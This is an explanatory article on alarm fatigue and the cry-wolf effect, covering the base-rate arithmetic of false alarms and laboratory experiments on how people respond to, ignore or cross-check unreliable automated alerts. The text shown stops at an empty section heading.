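# Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect: how people respond to automated alerts that are often false

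## Why are most alarms false even when the detector is good?

An alarm is a signal from an automatic detector that a case may need human action: the beep of a heart monitor, a collision warning in a cockpit, a flag on a suspicious payment. In many workplaces, most alarms are false or call for no action. People who receive many such alarms tend to respond to fewer of them, respond later, or switch them off. Researchers have studied this behaviour since at least the 1980s, mostly under the names "cry-wolf effect" and "alarm fatigue". Much of the problem arises because the events that detectors look for are rare, so even a good detector can produce more false alarms than true ones.

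On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, a fatal collision that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Metro located its trains by track circuits, sections of rail carrying an electrical signal that a train's wheels divert. One circuit began to fail on 17 June, after a crew replaced a part, and for five days it missed almost every train that crossed it. Those failures would have set off alarms in the control centre, but the software there was already producing about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week. About 5,000 were for circuits that registered a train on empty track, and about 3,000 were for circuits that registered empty track where the software had calculated that there was a train. Metro had classed all of these alarms as minor, and the software cleared a minor alarm after a minute if nobody acknowledged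 it.

The NTSB concluded that this volume of alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. That is an inference about their state of mind, and the investigators had other explanations. It was unclear what a controller should do about such an alarm, and Metro had not designed the display to warn of collisions. The accident shows how a true alarm can get lost among thousands of others, but it is harder to say how much the controllers' dulled attention contributed.

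### Cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond to fewer alarms, or respond more slowly, because earlier alarms were false. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) traces the idea to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who published a book on false alarms in 1984. The name assumes that people's responses change because they have learned that the alarm is often wrong.

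Alarm fatigue is a broader term, used mostly in health care, for a weakened response after exposure to many alarms, whatever the cause. Pelter and Drew (2015), in *Harm From Alarm Fatigue*, apply it to clinicians desensitized by countless alarms, many of them false or clinically irrelevant. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, call it a "multifactorial" desensitization that can lead to a late, inadequate or missing response.

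Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect can each occur without the other. If an office fire alarm sounds three times a year, always because of burnt toast, people can learn to stay seated even though they aren't weary of alarms. A nurse who hears two hundred accurate but trivial alarms in a shift may stop noticing them even though none was false. Most hospital wards probably have some of both, which makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone why staff don't respond to an alarm.

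### Four outcomes and a threshold

The simplest detector classifies each case as critical or normal and sounds an alarm when it classifies a case as critical. An alarm is a hit if the case is actually critical and a false alarm if it is normal. Silence is a miss if the case is critical and a correct rejection if it is normal. Two rates sum up the detector's performance. The hit rate (also called sensitivity) is the share of critical cases that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that do.

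An alarm usually depends on a measurement. A smoke detector measures particles in the air, but fires and frying pans both produce a lot of them. The readings overlap, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, describes a detector by two quantities. One is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average reading in critical cases and the average reading in harmless ones, measured in standard deviations. The other is the threshold at which the alarm sounds. A better sensor increases d′ and can reduce both missed fires and false alarms. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so a lower threshold catches more fires but also causes more false alarms.

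Designers mostly choose the lower threshold. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, call this the fail-safe approach because the priority is to avoid misses, and they observe that it makes most decision aids prone to false alarms. For example, Pelter and Drew say that heart monitor manufacturers never want to miss an important disturbance of heart rhythm, so they set the alarms to "err on the safe side". The hit rate is close to 100%, but the monitors also sound for many tracings of normal rhythms.

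Accepting many false alarms can be reasonable when a miss is much more harmful. Suppose that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. To minimise expected harm, the system should sound the alarm whenever the chance of a real emergency exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. Alarms near that threshold will be false about 99% of the time, even though the threshold is set correctly. But the calculation assumes that people act on every true alarm, so it no longer holds if they respond less to alarms that are seldom true.

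Buyers may not correct the designers' choice either. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) studied what experimental subjects would pay for warning signals. When danger was unlikely, the subjects did not fully adjust their offers as false alarms became more costly. The economists think the results are best explained by a rule of thumb that lumps false alarms and misses together as errors. It is not known whether hospitals and railways buy equipment the same way. If they do, they give too little weight to false alarms when danger is unlikely, which is when false alarms are most common.

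### What the base rate does

The hit rate and the false alarm rate each start from the truth about a case. Someone who has just heard an alarm does not know the truth, and needs to reason in the other direction. Two further measures serve that purpose:

PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct. Manzey and colleagues argue that PPV and NPV matter more for behaviour than the underlying hit rate and false alarm rate, because operators can form an impression of the predictive values from experience but seldom see the underlying rates.

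Suppose a very good detector, with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, checks 100,000 cases, of which one in 1,000 is critical.

| | Critical cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 hits | 999 false alarms | 1,098 |
| Silence | 1 miss | 98,901 correct rejections | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The PPV is 99 ÷ 1,098, or about 9%. Ten in eleven alarms are false, even though the detector classifies 99% of cases correctly, because harmless cases far outnumber critical ones. Misclassifying 1% of the 99,900 harmless cases produces 999 false alarms, compared with 99 true alarms from the 100 critical cases. The NPV is above 99.99%, so a case that doesn't trigger an alarm is almost certainly harmless.

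The same calculation has a compact form in odds:

true alarms : false alarms = (critical cases : harmless cases) × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The detector determines only the last term, here 99 ÷ 1 = 99. The rest depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are critical. When the odds of a critical case are 1 to 999, multiplying them by 99 still leaves about ten false alarms for each true one. The next table varies the base rate and keeps the detector the same.

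| Base rate | PPV | False alarms per true alarm | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10 | 99.999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 101 | 99.9999% |

Manzey and colleagues used this relation to design their experiments. They varied the alarms' PPV from 0.1 to 0.9 by changing how often critical events occurred. As the PPV rose, the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

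This also explains why a device can pass its tests and then exasperate the people who use it. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) gives the example of an imaginary air cargo scanner, tested on 100 items with explosives inside and 10,000 without. It catches 90 of the 100 and gives a false alarm on 500 of the 10,000. The developer sees a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, both good, but the operator sees 590 alarms, of which 90 are true, a PPV of 15%. Even this test is generous, since about one item in a hundred contains explosives. If the figure were one in 100,000, the same scanner would give more than 5,500 false alarms for every true one. Cazares points out that managers can often roughly estimate the base rate before they buy a detector, so a low PPV need not surprise them, and it does not by itself prove that the detector is bad.

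Raising the detector's threshold makes a larger share of its alarms true, but it also misses more critical cases. If the readings follow two bell curves of equal width, as textbook signal detection theory assumes, the detector in the worked example has a d′ of about 4.65. At a base rate of one in 1,000, raising the threshold until the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% increases the PPV from 9% to just under half, but lowers the hit rate from 99% to about 94%. Lowering the threshold until the false alarm rate reaches 5% catches almost all of the remaining critical cases, a gain of less than one in a hundred, and reduces the PPV to 2%. Near the fail-safe end, avoiding each further miss therefore adds an enormous number of false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what people do with the alarms.

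A flood of false alarms can also come from a few faulty sensors, not just from the rarity of real events. In Washington, about 100 of some 3,000 track circuits produced most of the alarms, because certain circuits kept switching between "vacant" and "occupied" with no train nearby. The formulas use an average false alarm rate, which can hide a few bad sources like these. Repair crews can fix such sources, even though they can't change a low base rate.

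### Three figures that people confuse

The detector in the worked example has a false alarm rate of 1%, yet 91% of its alarms are false, because the two percentages have different denominators. The false alarm rate is the 999 false alarms divided by the 99,900 harmless cases. The share of alarms that are false is the same 999 divided by all 1,098 alarms, which equals 100% minus the PPV. A manufacturer that quotes the 1% and customers who complain about the 91% can therefore both be right.

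The share of alarms that are nonactionable can be higher than the share that are false. A nonactionable alarm is one that calls for no intervention, either because it is false or because it is true but unimportant. If a third of the 99 true alarms were for problems that would pass by themselves, 1,032 of the 1,098 alarms, or 94%, would be nonactionable. In hospitals the gap between the two shares can be much wider, because a monitor may correctly report that a patient's pulse has crossed a limit that was unsuitable for that patient.

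The count also depends on what the researcher accepts as an action. Klopfenstein and colleagues report that the international standard for medical alarms calls an alarm actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. In their own study of hospital records, they instead asked whether staff did intervene, and they didn't count examining the patient, changing the alarm limits or putting a slipped sensor back. If a nurse goes to the bed, finds the patient well and reattaches a sensor, the alarm is therefore nonactionable. This rule is defensible, but it produces a higher share of nonactionable alarms than one that counted the visit. Because it depends on what staff did, an alarm they wrongly ignored could also be recorded as nonactionable. In *False Alarms and Human-Machine Warning Systems*, Zabyshny and Ragland (2003) raise the related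 difficulty that researchers decide what a false alarm is in most studies, while people may well adjust their behaviour to their own idea of one.

The Maryland Office of Health Care Quality (2006) described a death that shows why it matters to distinguish false alarms from nonactionable ones, which are correct but require no response. A hospital patient lay on the floor for almost 30 minutes while a "leads fail" alarm sounded, the signal that a monitor has lost contact with the electrodes on the body. Nobody came until housekeeping staff found the patient, and resuscitation failed. Staff on that unit treated the alarm as low priority because leads come off whenever someone bathes a patient or takes one elsewhere. The alarm was correct on those occasions but nonactionable nearly every time, so a study that counted only technically false alarms would have found nothing wrong with it.

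### Better operators, worse warnings

In many jobs, the person who receives the alarms also influences the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous event occurs. A careful plant operator corrects a drift in temperature long before it becomes dangerous, and a careful driver keeps enough distance that a collision is seldom imminent. Because better operators prevent more of these events, the warnings they receive generally have lower predictive value. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, worked out this effect for simple two-state warnings and demonstrated it in an experiment.

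The table of base rates shows the size of the effect. Suppose two operators use the 99%-and-1% detector. The weaker operator allows one situation in 100 to become critical, and half of that operator's alarms are true. The stronger operator prevents nine out of ten of those emergencies, so only one situation in 1,000 becomes critical and the PPV drops to 9%. Over 100,000 situations, the weaker operator hears 1,980 alarms, of which 990 are false, and the stronger one hears 1,098, of which 999 are false. The total falls by almost half because true alarms drop from 990 to 99. The number of false alarms hardly changes because there are about as many harmless situations as before.

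A manufacturer therefore cannot print a PPV in the manual and expect it to hold for every user. A hospital unit or control room may have a low PPV because its detector is poor or because its staff are good at preventing emergencies, and the PPV alone does not show which. A rising PPV can be a bad sign, because it may mean that more emergencies are getting through. Skilled operators who prevent most emergencies also learn from experience that alarms are nearly always wrong. If prevention then slips, say because the unit is short of staff, a larger share of the alarms will be real, but the operators will be used to discounting them.

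This effect occurs only if the false alarm rate stays roughly the same. An operator who keeps the temperature far below the limit may also stop random fluctuations from crossing it, and then false alarms decline along with true ones. How far the PPV falls in a given workplace depends on how fast true alarms decline relative to false ones.

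## How often do people respond when they know many alarms are false?

People who know that many alarms are false usually answer fewer of them, but individuals differ a great deal. Some answer nearly all alarms and others answer nearly none, which psychologists call extreme responding. Many fall in between. In what psychologists call probability matching, people answer about the same share of alarms as they believe to be true, so someone who thinks that 30% of alarms are true answers about 30% of them.

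### Two experiments from 1995

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) wanted to confirm that the cry-wolf effect exists and to measure its size. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that needed both thought and hand control, and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the condition. Each alarm combined a green, yellow or red light with a low-, medium- or high-urgency sound from a civilian aircraft cockpit.

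About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms they could expect to be true. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the experiment, these students answered every alarm when 75% were true, or none when 25% were.

The students could tell some alarms from others by their colour and sound, so a middling response rate could come from selective answering. For example, a student might have answered every red alarm and skipped every green one. Bliss (1993) reports in his dissertation on the experiment, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. Selective answering therefore probably accounts for a small part of the matching.

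In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a background tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to warnings. People responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low PPVs, response times clustered around two values, one short and one long, so an average would describe few of the actual responses.

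According to Manzey and colleagues, participants in this experiment mostly responded quickly at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and mostly slowly at 0.25, the lowest value that Getty's team tested. The PPV at which people stop hurrying would presumably change with the payoffs. Getty and colleagues judged their participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties on offer, and a larger penalty for late responses would have made hurrying worthwhile at a lower PPV.

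The two experiments are hard to reconcile. Matching is a poor strategy for minimizing errors, as the arithmetic below shows, yet Getty's participants did close to the best they could. Part of the difference may come from what the experimenters measured, since a count of responses includes slow ones.

### The mixture behind an average

The first of the four experiments by Manzey and colleagues covered a wider range of PPVs and reported what individuals did. The 56 participants, all students, played operators in a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an automatic quality check passed judgement on containers, about six a minute. When a red light signalled a faulty product, the student had five seconds to click a "rework" button or let the container through. Nothing else on the screen showed whether the alarm was true. (In the later experiments, students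 could look at further data before deciding.)

Each student worked with a single PPV of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Students first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision. They then estimated how many hits and errors the detector had made, mostly accurately, and saw the true figures. Their behaviour in the two measured blocks of 100 containers therefore shows how people respond when they know the PPV well. A correct decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and a correct chemical order earned 1.5. Students could earn up to €8 from their points, on top of a basic €7.

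In the second block, students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 answered about 16% of them on average, while those whose alarms had a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9 answered almost all. The response rate rose sharply between PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7. At PPVs up to 0.5, the averages looked like nearly perfect probability matching, in which the share of alarms answered equals the share that are true.

Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 used a mixed strategy of answering some and ignoring others, and three, one in each group, answered nearly all. Of the 21 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9, 16 answered almost every alarm, and the other five, all in the 0.7 group, used a mixed strategy.

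A group's average response rate can equal the share of alarms that are true even when no individual's rate does. Suppose ten operators face alarms of which 30% are true. If seven ignore every alarm and three answer every alarm, the group answers 30%, the same as if each operator had answered 30%. The 16% average in the experiment arose in a similar way. The 35 students were split into three groups of about a dozen, so one student who answered nearly every alarm added about 8 percentage points to the group's average, half of the 16%.

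This difference matters a good deal in a workplace. In a team of matchers, whoever is on duty has a 30% chance of answering each true alarm. In the mixed team, an alarm will be answered only if one of the three people who answer every alarm is on shift. The two teams would also react differently to a better detector. If the PPV rose from 0.3 to 0.4, each matcher would answer a few more alarms, while in the mixed team most people might not change and one might switch from ignoring every alarm to answering every alarm.

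Bliss and colleagues classified individuals, so their finding that 90% of participants matched is not simply an averaging error. But matching may be less common than that. In Manzey's experiment, 35 of 56 students (more than 60%) were extreme responders, compared with 10% in the earlier experiment. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2003 review by Bliss of his own studies, in which up to 52% of participants were extreme responders when they had no way to check the alarms.

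Some of the gap comes from how extreme responding was defined. Manzey's team counted anyone who answered or ignored at least 90% of alarms as extreme, so at a PPV of 0.1 or 0.9, someone whose response rate matched the PPV perfectly would also count as extreme. But this cannot explain the results for groups with PPVs in between. Even when half of the alarms were true, some students ignored more than 90% of them.

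Experiments on matching without alarms have found the same variety. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose repeatedly between two shapes, one that paid out 70% of the time and one that paid out 30%. Of 39 people who made 480 choices, 13 ended up choosing the better shape nearly every time and 11 matched. Another eight fell between those two strategies, six chose more or less at random, and one could have been either matching or choosing at random. In *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), people forecast which of two colours was in the majority. Their average behaviour also fell between pure matching and the best strategy, which suggests that the tendency to match varies across people.

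Matching is therefore a common strategy, but it doesn't reliably predict how many alarms a given person will answer. Even the weaker claim that people answer more alarms when more are true has exceptions. In a study of warning sounds in dynamic road scenes, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The same paper cites other driving studies in which compliance with warnings stayed about the same while false alarm rates varied.

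### What matching costs in accuracy

Suppose that a share q of alarms is true, and that a person answers a share q of them without any way of telling which are true. The person correctly answers q × q of all the alarms and correctly ignores (1 − q) × (1 − q), so

accuracy = q² + (1 − q)²

When 30% of alarms are true (q = 0.3), a person who matches that rate by responding to 30% of alarms at random is right 0.09 + 0.49 = 58% of the time. That is 12 percentage points less accurate than ignoring every alarm, which would be right 70% of the time, and the person still responds to only 30% of the true alarms.

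| PPV (q) | Accuracy of a matcher | Best all-or-none accuracy | True alarms the matcher answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 90%, ignoring all | 10% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 75%, ignoring all | 25% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 70%, ignoring all | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50%, either way | 50% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 70%, answering all | 70% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90%, answering all | 90% |

An all-or-none policy is the most accurate because every alarm looks the same to the person who hears it. Answering an alarm is right with probability q, the PPV, and ignoring it is right with probability 1 − q. The person is therefore right most often by ignoring every alarm if q is below one half and answering every alarm if q is above it. Matching the response rate to the PPV loses the most accuracy at PPVs of 0.25 and 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the all-or-none policy. It loses none at 0.5, where every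 strategy is right half the time.

Under the scoring in Manzey's experiment, someone who ignored 100 alarms with a PPV of 0.3 would earn 80 points, and a matcher, who answered 30% of them, would earn 32. Students in that group who used a mixed strategy answered 47% of alarms on average, which would earn about 5 points. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, so students with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed more chemical orders than those with PPVs of 0.7 or 0.9, who were busy answering alarms.

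### When it pays to answer every alarm

Accuracy treats a needless response and an ignored emergency as equally bad. In most real settings they are not, so a sensible operator would weigh each error by its cost. Let F be the cost of responding to a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Answering an alarm then costs (1 − PPV) × F on average, because the response is wasted whenever the alarm is false. Ignoring it costs PPV × M on average. Answering is cheaper when PPV × M is greater than (1 − PPV) × F, which rearranges to

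answer every alarm if PPV > F ÷ (F + M)

and otherwise ignore them all. When the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half, as in the accuracy calculation. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, analyses what a rational response would be with the example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. If a failed engine is 100 times as bad as a needless response, the threshold is the roughly 1% found in the previous section, so a pilot should respond even if 98% of the warnings are false.

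Acting on a false alert can also cost more than doubting a true one. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes an alert that tells a control-room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Starting the cleaning when the container is not empty loses an average of 5,040 shekels, while sending someone to inspect the container when the alert is correct loses 750. Starting the cleaning is therefore worthwhile only if the alert is true more than 5,040 ÷ 5,790, or about 87%, of the time. In the example it is true more than 99.99% of the time, so the operator should always comply, even when they suspect that the alert is wrong.

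If the designer set the detector's threshold by the same rule and weighed misses against false alarms correctly, every alarm is worth answering. An operator who reasonably ignores such alarms must be weighing the two errors differently from the designer. Perhaps the operator includes the work that each alarm interrupts, or doesn't personally bear the harm of a miss.

The cost rule also makes mixed strategies harder to explain. A student in Manzey's experiment might have felt that letting a faulty container through was worse than the points suggested. That would lower the threshold and could justify answering every alarm at a PPV of 0.3, but no values of F and M would justify answering only 47% of them. But the rule assumes that every response is equally burdensome. If a nurse can manage five alarms an hour but not fifty, because each response takes time from more important work than the last,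 answering only some of them may be the best policy.

### Accurate but unsafe

The worked example in the previous section shows that the more accurate way of responding to alarms can be less safe. In 100,000 cases, the detector gave 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, and missed one emergency. An operator who answers every alarm makes 1,000 errors, counting the detector's own miss. One who ignores every alarm makes only 100 errors and is right in 99.9% of cases. But those 100 errors are all of the emergencies, so the outcome is the same as having no detector.

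If each miss does 100 times as much harm as a false response, ignoring every alarm does as much harm as 10,000 false responses, and answering every alarm does as much as about 1,100. An operator who matched their response rate to the PPV of 9% would answer about nine of the 99 true alarms. The total harm would equal about 9,200 false responses, nearly as much as ignoring every alarm. Protection depends on the detector's hit rate multiplied by the share of true alarms that the operator answers. Here the detector's hit rate is 99%, but the detector and operator together have a hit rate of only about 9%.

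For this reason, Manzey and colleagues call it rational to ignore alarms with a PPV below one half, but only when misses are not much worse than false alarms, and they add that this choice is not rational with respect to safety. The students in their experiment lost two points for every wrong decision, so the experiment can't show how many operators would ignore alarms with the same PPV in a plant where a miss could kill somebody. Feedback may also mislead operators in such a plant. If true alarms are rare, an operator who ignores every alarm can go for months without a bad outcome, and so see no evidence that the policy is wrong.

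### Why people match

Psychologists have tried to explain probability matching since the 1950s, mostly with tasks that contain no alarms. In a typical task, a person predicts hundreds of times which of two lights will come on. One light comes on 70% of the time, in random order, so the best strategy is to predict it every time, but few people do so from the start. According to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017), researchers do not agree on why, but the most influential explanation is that people search for patterns.

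On this view, people don't believe the sequence is random, so they try out rules such as "left follows two rights" and end up predicting each light about as often as it appears. Several findings support this. When researchers made a sequence look more random, people chose the likelier option more often. People whose predictions most closely match the frequencies in a random sequence are also better at finding a real pattern when there is one. Saldana and colleagues argue that patterns are harder to look for among three options than among two. With three options, 26 of their 39 participants chose the best one nearly every time, twice as many as with two. Guinea baboons, which presumably don't look for patterns in the same way, settled on the best option in both versions when a wrong choice earned no food.

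But in *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice*, Ellerby and Tunney (2017) tried two ways to stop people from looking for patterns, and neither reduced matching. They first paid 120 people two pence for each correct prediction over 420 trials, at odds of 70 to 30. They told half of them that the sequence had no pattern, but this did not weaken people's belief in one. In a second experiment, with 60 people, they hid the individual outcomes and reported only a score after every ten trials. People's belief in patterns may be hard to shift, in which case these experiments never removed the supposed cause of matching.

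People who were told at the start that the split was 70 to 30 chose the likelier light more often than those who weren't, and the difference persisted into the last third of the task, when the others had had ample time to learn. This supports another explanation, expectation matching: people understand that about seven of the next ten lights will be blue, and predict seven blues because that feels natural, without asking whether it will earn the most. Those who reason about it do better. Ellerby and Tunney found that people who said they had relied on strategy over intuition chose the best option more often. They also cite an earlier study in which 74% of those who scored high on a test of overriding one's first intuition chose the best option consistently, against 11% of low scorers. Larger payments reduce matching too, perhaps because they make it worth the effort to think.

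Ordinary trial and error may explain much of the rest. A person who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss will match perfectly without knowing any probabilities, because each choice copies the previous outcome. Feher da Silva and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults to see how much each habit hurt performance. They estimated that 85% of the participants searched for patterns, but that the search impaired performance by only 6%. The estimated impact was 19% for exploration, which means trying the worse option to learn more, and 13% for giving too much weight to recent outcomes. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how people learn, but they show that a habit can be very common and still account for little of the loss in performance.

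Matching is sensible in some competitive situations. *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (2026) analyses a race among searchers who all receive the same unreliable directions. If everyone else follows the directions, a searcher who ignores them can look elsewhere without rivals. With very many searchers, the stable outcome is for each to trust the directions about as often as they are right. An operator alone with an alarm has no rivals, so this reasoning does not justify matching in a control room.

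The alarm experiments have tested very little of this directly. None of the experiments by Bliss, Getty or Manzey compared people who had reason to expect a pattern in the alarms with people who had none. Manzey's design provides some indirect evidence, because the alarms came in random order and the students had seen the true figures. The buzzer that marked wrong decisions sounded only during practice, so in the measured blocks the students could hardly have been copying the last outcome or experimenting to learn more. Yet 16 of the 35 students with low PPVs used a mixed strategy. Learning from recent outcomes is therefore unlikely to explain their behavior, and Manzey and colleagues think pattern-seeking is unlikely too, though they can't fully exclude it. Expectation matching remains possible, since it requires only a belief about the share of true alarms. If it is the cause, overstating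 that share should make people respond more often.

The students who used a mixed strategy also answered more alarms than theories of matching predict: 66% when half were true and 84% when 70% were true. Their response rate of 47% at a PPV of 0.3 was higher than predicted too, but with only five students the difference from 30% was not statistically significant. The 20% at a PPV of 0.1 means little, because anyone who answered 10% or less was counted as an extreme responder instead. In the prediction tasks, people who depart from matching tend to favour the likelier option, which at a PPV of 0.3 would mean answering fewer than 30% of alarms. Random errors would pull response rates towards one half, so they could explain the 47% but not the 66% or the 84%.

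Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm, and answered some of them as a compromise between respecting the alarm and doing their other work. An older experiment is consistent with this. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave people warnings of differing validity and found that they only partly adjusted their responses to it. Even at the end of the experiment, they were still responding to warnings that carried no valid information. They found these especially hard to ignore when the display merged the warning with the other information they were judging.

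## Does being able to check an alarm stop people ignoring it?

Being able to check an alarm mostly stops people ignoring it, at least in short laboratory sessions. When students could look at further data before deciding about an alarm, very few of them ignored most alarms, even when 90% were false, because they checked instead. But checking took time from their other work, and some students went back to ignoring alarms when that work increased.

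### Comply, ignore or check

Someone who hears a smoke detector can leave the building, stay put, or look for smoke first. Leaving is compliance, which means doing what the alarm directs. Looking for smoke is a cross-check. Manzey and colleagues describe the decision in two stages. People first judge whether the alarm is likely enough to be true that they can comply straight away, or likely enough to be false that they can ignore it. If it is neither, they look at other data and decide again. Some alarms can't be cross-checked. An air traffic controller can look at the traffic on a screen, but a pilot who gets an icing alert may have nothing else to consult.

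The cost rule from the previous section extends to this third option. F is again the cost of responding to a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Let C be the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. Checking is the cheapest option when C is lower than both the average cost of complying and the average cost of ignoring, that is, if

C ÷ M < PPV < 1 − C ÷ F

If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, the range of PPVs where checking is best is centred on 50%, where the alarm leaves people most uncertain. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless response, and a check is half as bad as a needless response, checking is best at any PPV between 0.5% and 50%. Most of the alarms people complain about probably fall in that range.

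### An eight-second check

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues used the same simulated chemical plant as their first, in which many students had ignored alarms they couldn't check. Eighty students took part, 16 at each PPV of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the screen now had a "check" button. After clicking it, a student chose the container from a list and waited two seconds for an image of the heat inside, which always showed correctly whether the product was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds in total, during which the student couldn't order chemicals.

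Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, although the researchers had expected students to check most at 0.5 and to ignore most alarms at 0.1. Of the 32 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block of 100 containers, and none ignored more than 90%. Students ignored slightly fewer alarms in the second block than in the first.

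At a PPV of 0.1, students made the correct decision about 98% of alarms, compared with the 90% they would have got right by ignoring every alarm. This gain matters much more for safety than its size suggests. A block contained about 42 alarms at this PPV, of which about four were true, and students made roughly one wrong decision per block. Even if every error was a miss, they caught about three of the four faulty containers, while ignoring every alarm would have caught none.

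Students made more mistakes when the alarms were more reliable, because they often complied without checking and so reworked containers that were fine. They were right about 82% of alarms at a PPV of 0.7 and 87% at 0.9.

### Why check the alarms that are probably false?

Ignoring an alarm with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.1 carries a 10% chance of error, and so does complying with an alarm with a PPV of 0.9. Students lost two points for either error. Yet those in the 0.9 group usually complied without checking, while those in the 0.1 group checked almost every alarm. Laziness can't explain this difference, since ignoring an alarm took no effort and complying took a couple of clicks.

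Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. The students had read that they were operators in a chemical plant, so they may have felt that a miss was worse than the points implied. Or people may find it easier to forgive themselves for wrongly following an automatic system than for wrongly ignoring it, whatever the consequences. The researchers mention early results from their own laboratory that favour the second explanation, but consider it unproven. The second explanation would be more useful to designers, because people would then tend to check doubtful alarms even where a miss did little harm.

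### What the checks cost

The researchers call frequent checking of mostly false alarms "over-checking" because it takes time from other work. Students whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less completed about 61 chemical orders per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment, where students could not check the alarms.

By the experiment's scoring, students checked too much at a PPV of 0.1 but not at 0.3. A student lost about 21 points from 14 fewer orders at 1.5 points each. Catching a faulty container gained two points and missing one lost two, so each catch was worth four points more than a miss. At a PPV of 0.1, checking every alarm would catch about four faulty containers per block, worth 16 points, slightly less than the 21 lost. At 0.3 it would catch about 14, worth 56 points. If a miss had lost even twice as many points as a needless response, checking every alarm would have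 been worthwhile at 0.1 too.

This comparison is rough because it involves two separate groups of students, and the second group could earn a bonus of up to €15, compared with €8 for the first. Some of the lost time also went on checking green lights, which signaled that a container was fine. Students checked almost none of the green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% of them when 93% were correct. A few misses by the detector made students rely less on green lights, which added to their work.

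### Evidence from other experiments

A fairer test assigns people at random to work with or without a check. Wiczorek and Manzey did this in the same simulated plant in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), where 43% of the alarms were true. Students who could not check the alarms responded to about 70% of them. Students who could check did so for 92%, complied with 1% without checking, and ignored about 7%. They made far fewer wrong decisions but also completed fewer chemical orders. Wiczorek and Manzey note that Gérard and Manzey (2010) also found that access to the raw data made people less likely to ignore alarms.

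Random assignment matters here because response rates vary a good deal between samples. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk used the same PPV of 43% with students who could not check the alarms. The students answered only 38 of 68 alarms (56%).

All of these experiments come from one research group in Berlin and use versions of one task. Bliss's 2003 review provides evidence from elsewhere. It is the source of the earlier figure of up to 52% extreme responders among people who couldn't check alarms, and according to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss found only 0–12% among people who could. But he included only PPVs of 0.50 to 0.75, where extreme responding mostly means answering every alarm. Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* also describes the review as finding that people who couldn't check were much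 more likely to follow every alarm. The review therefore shows that being able to check makes people more selective, but provides little evidence about whether it stops them ignoring alarms that are mostly false.

### Longer checks and busier people

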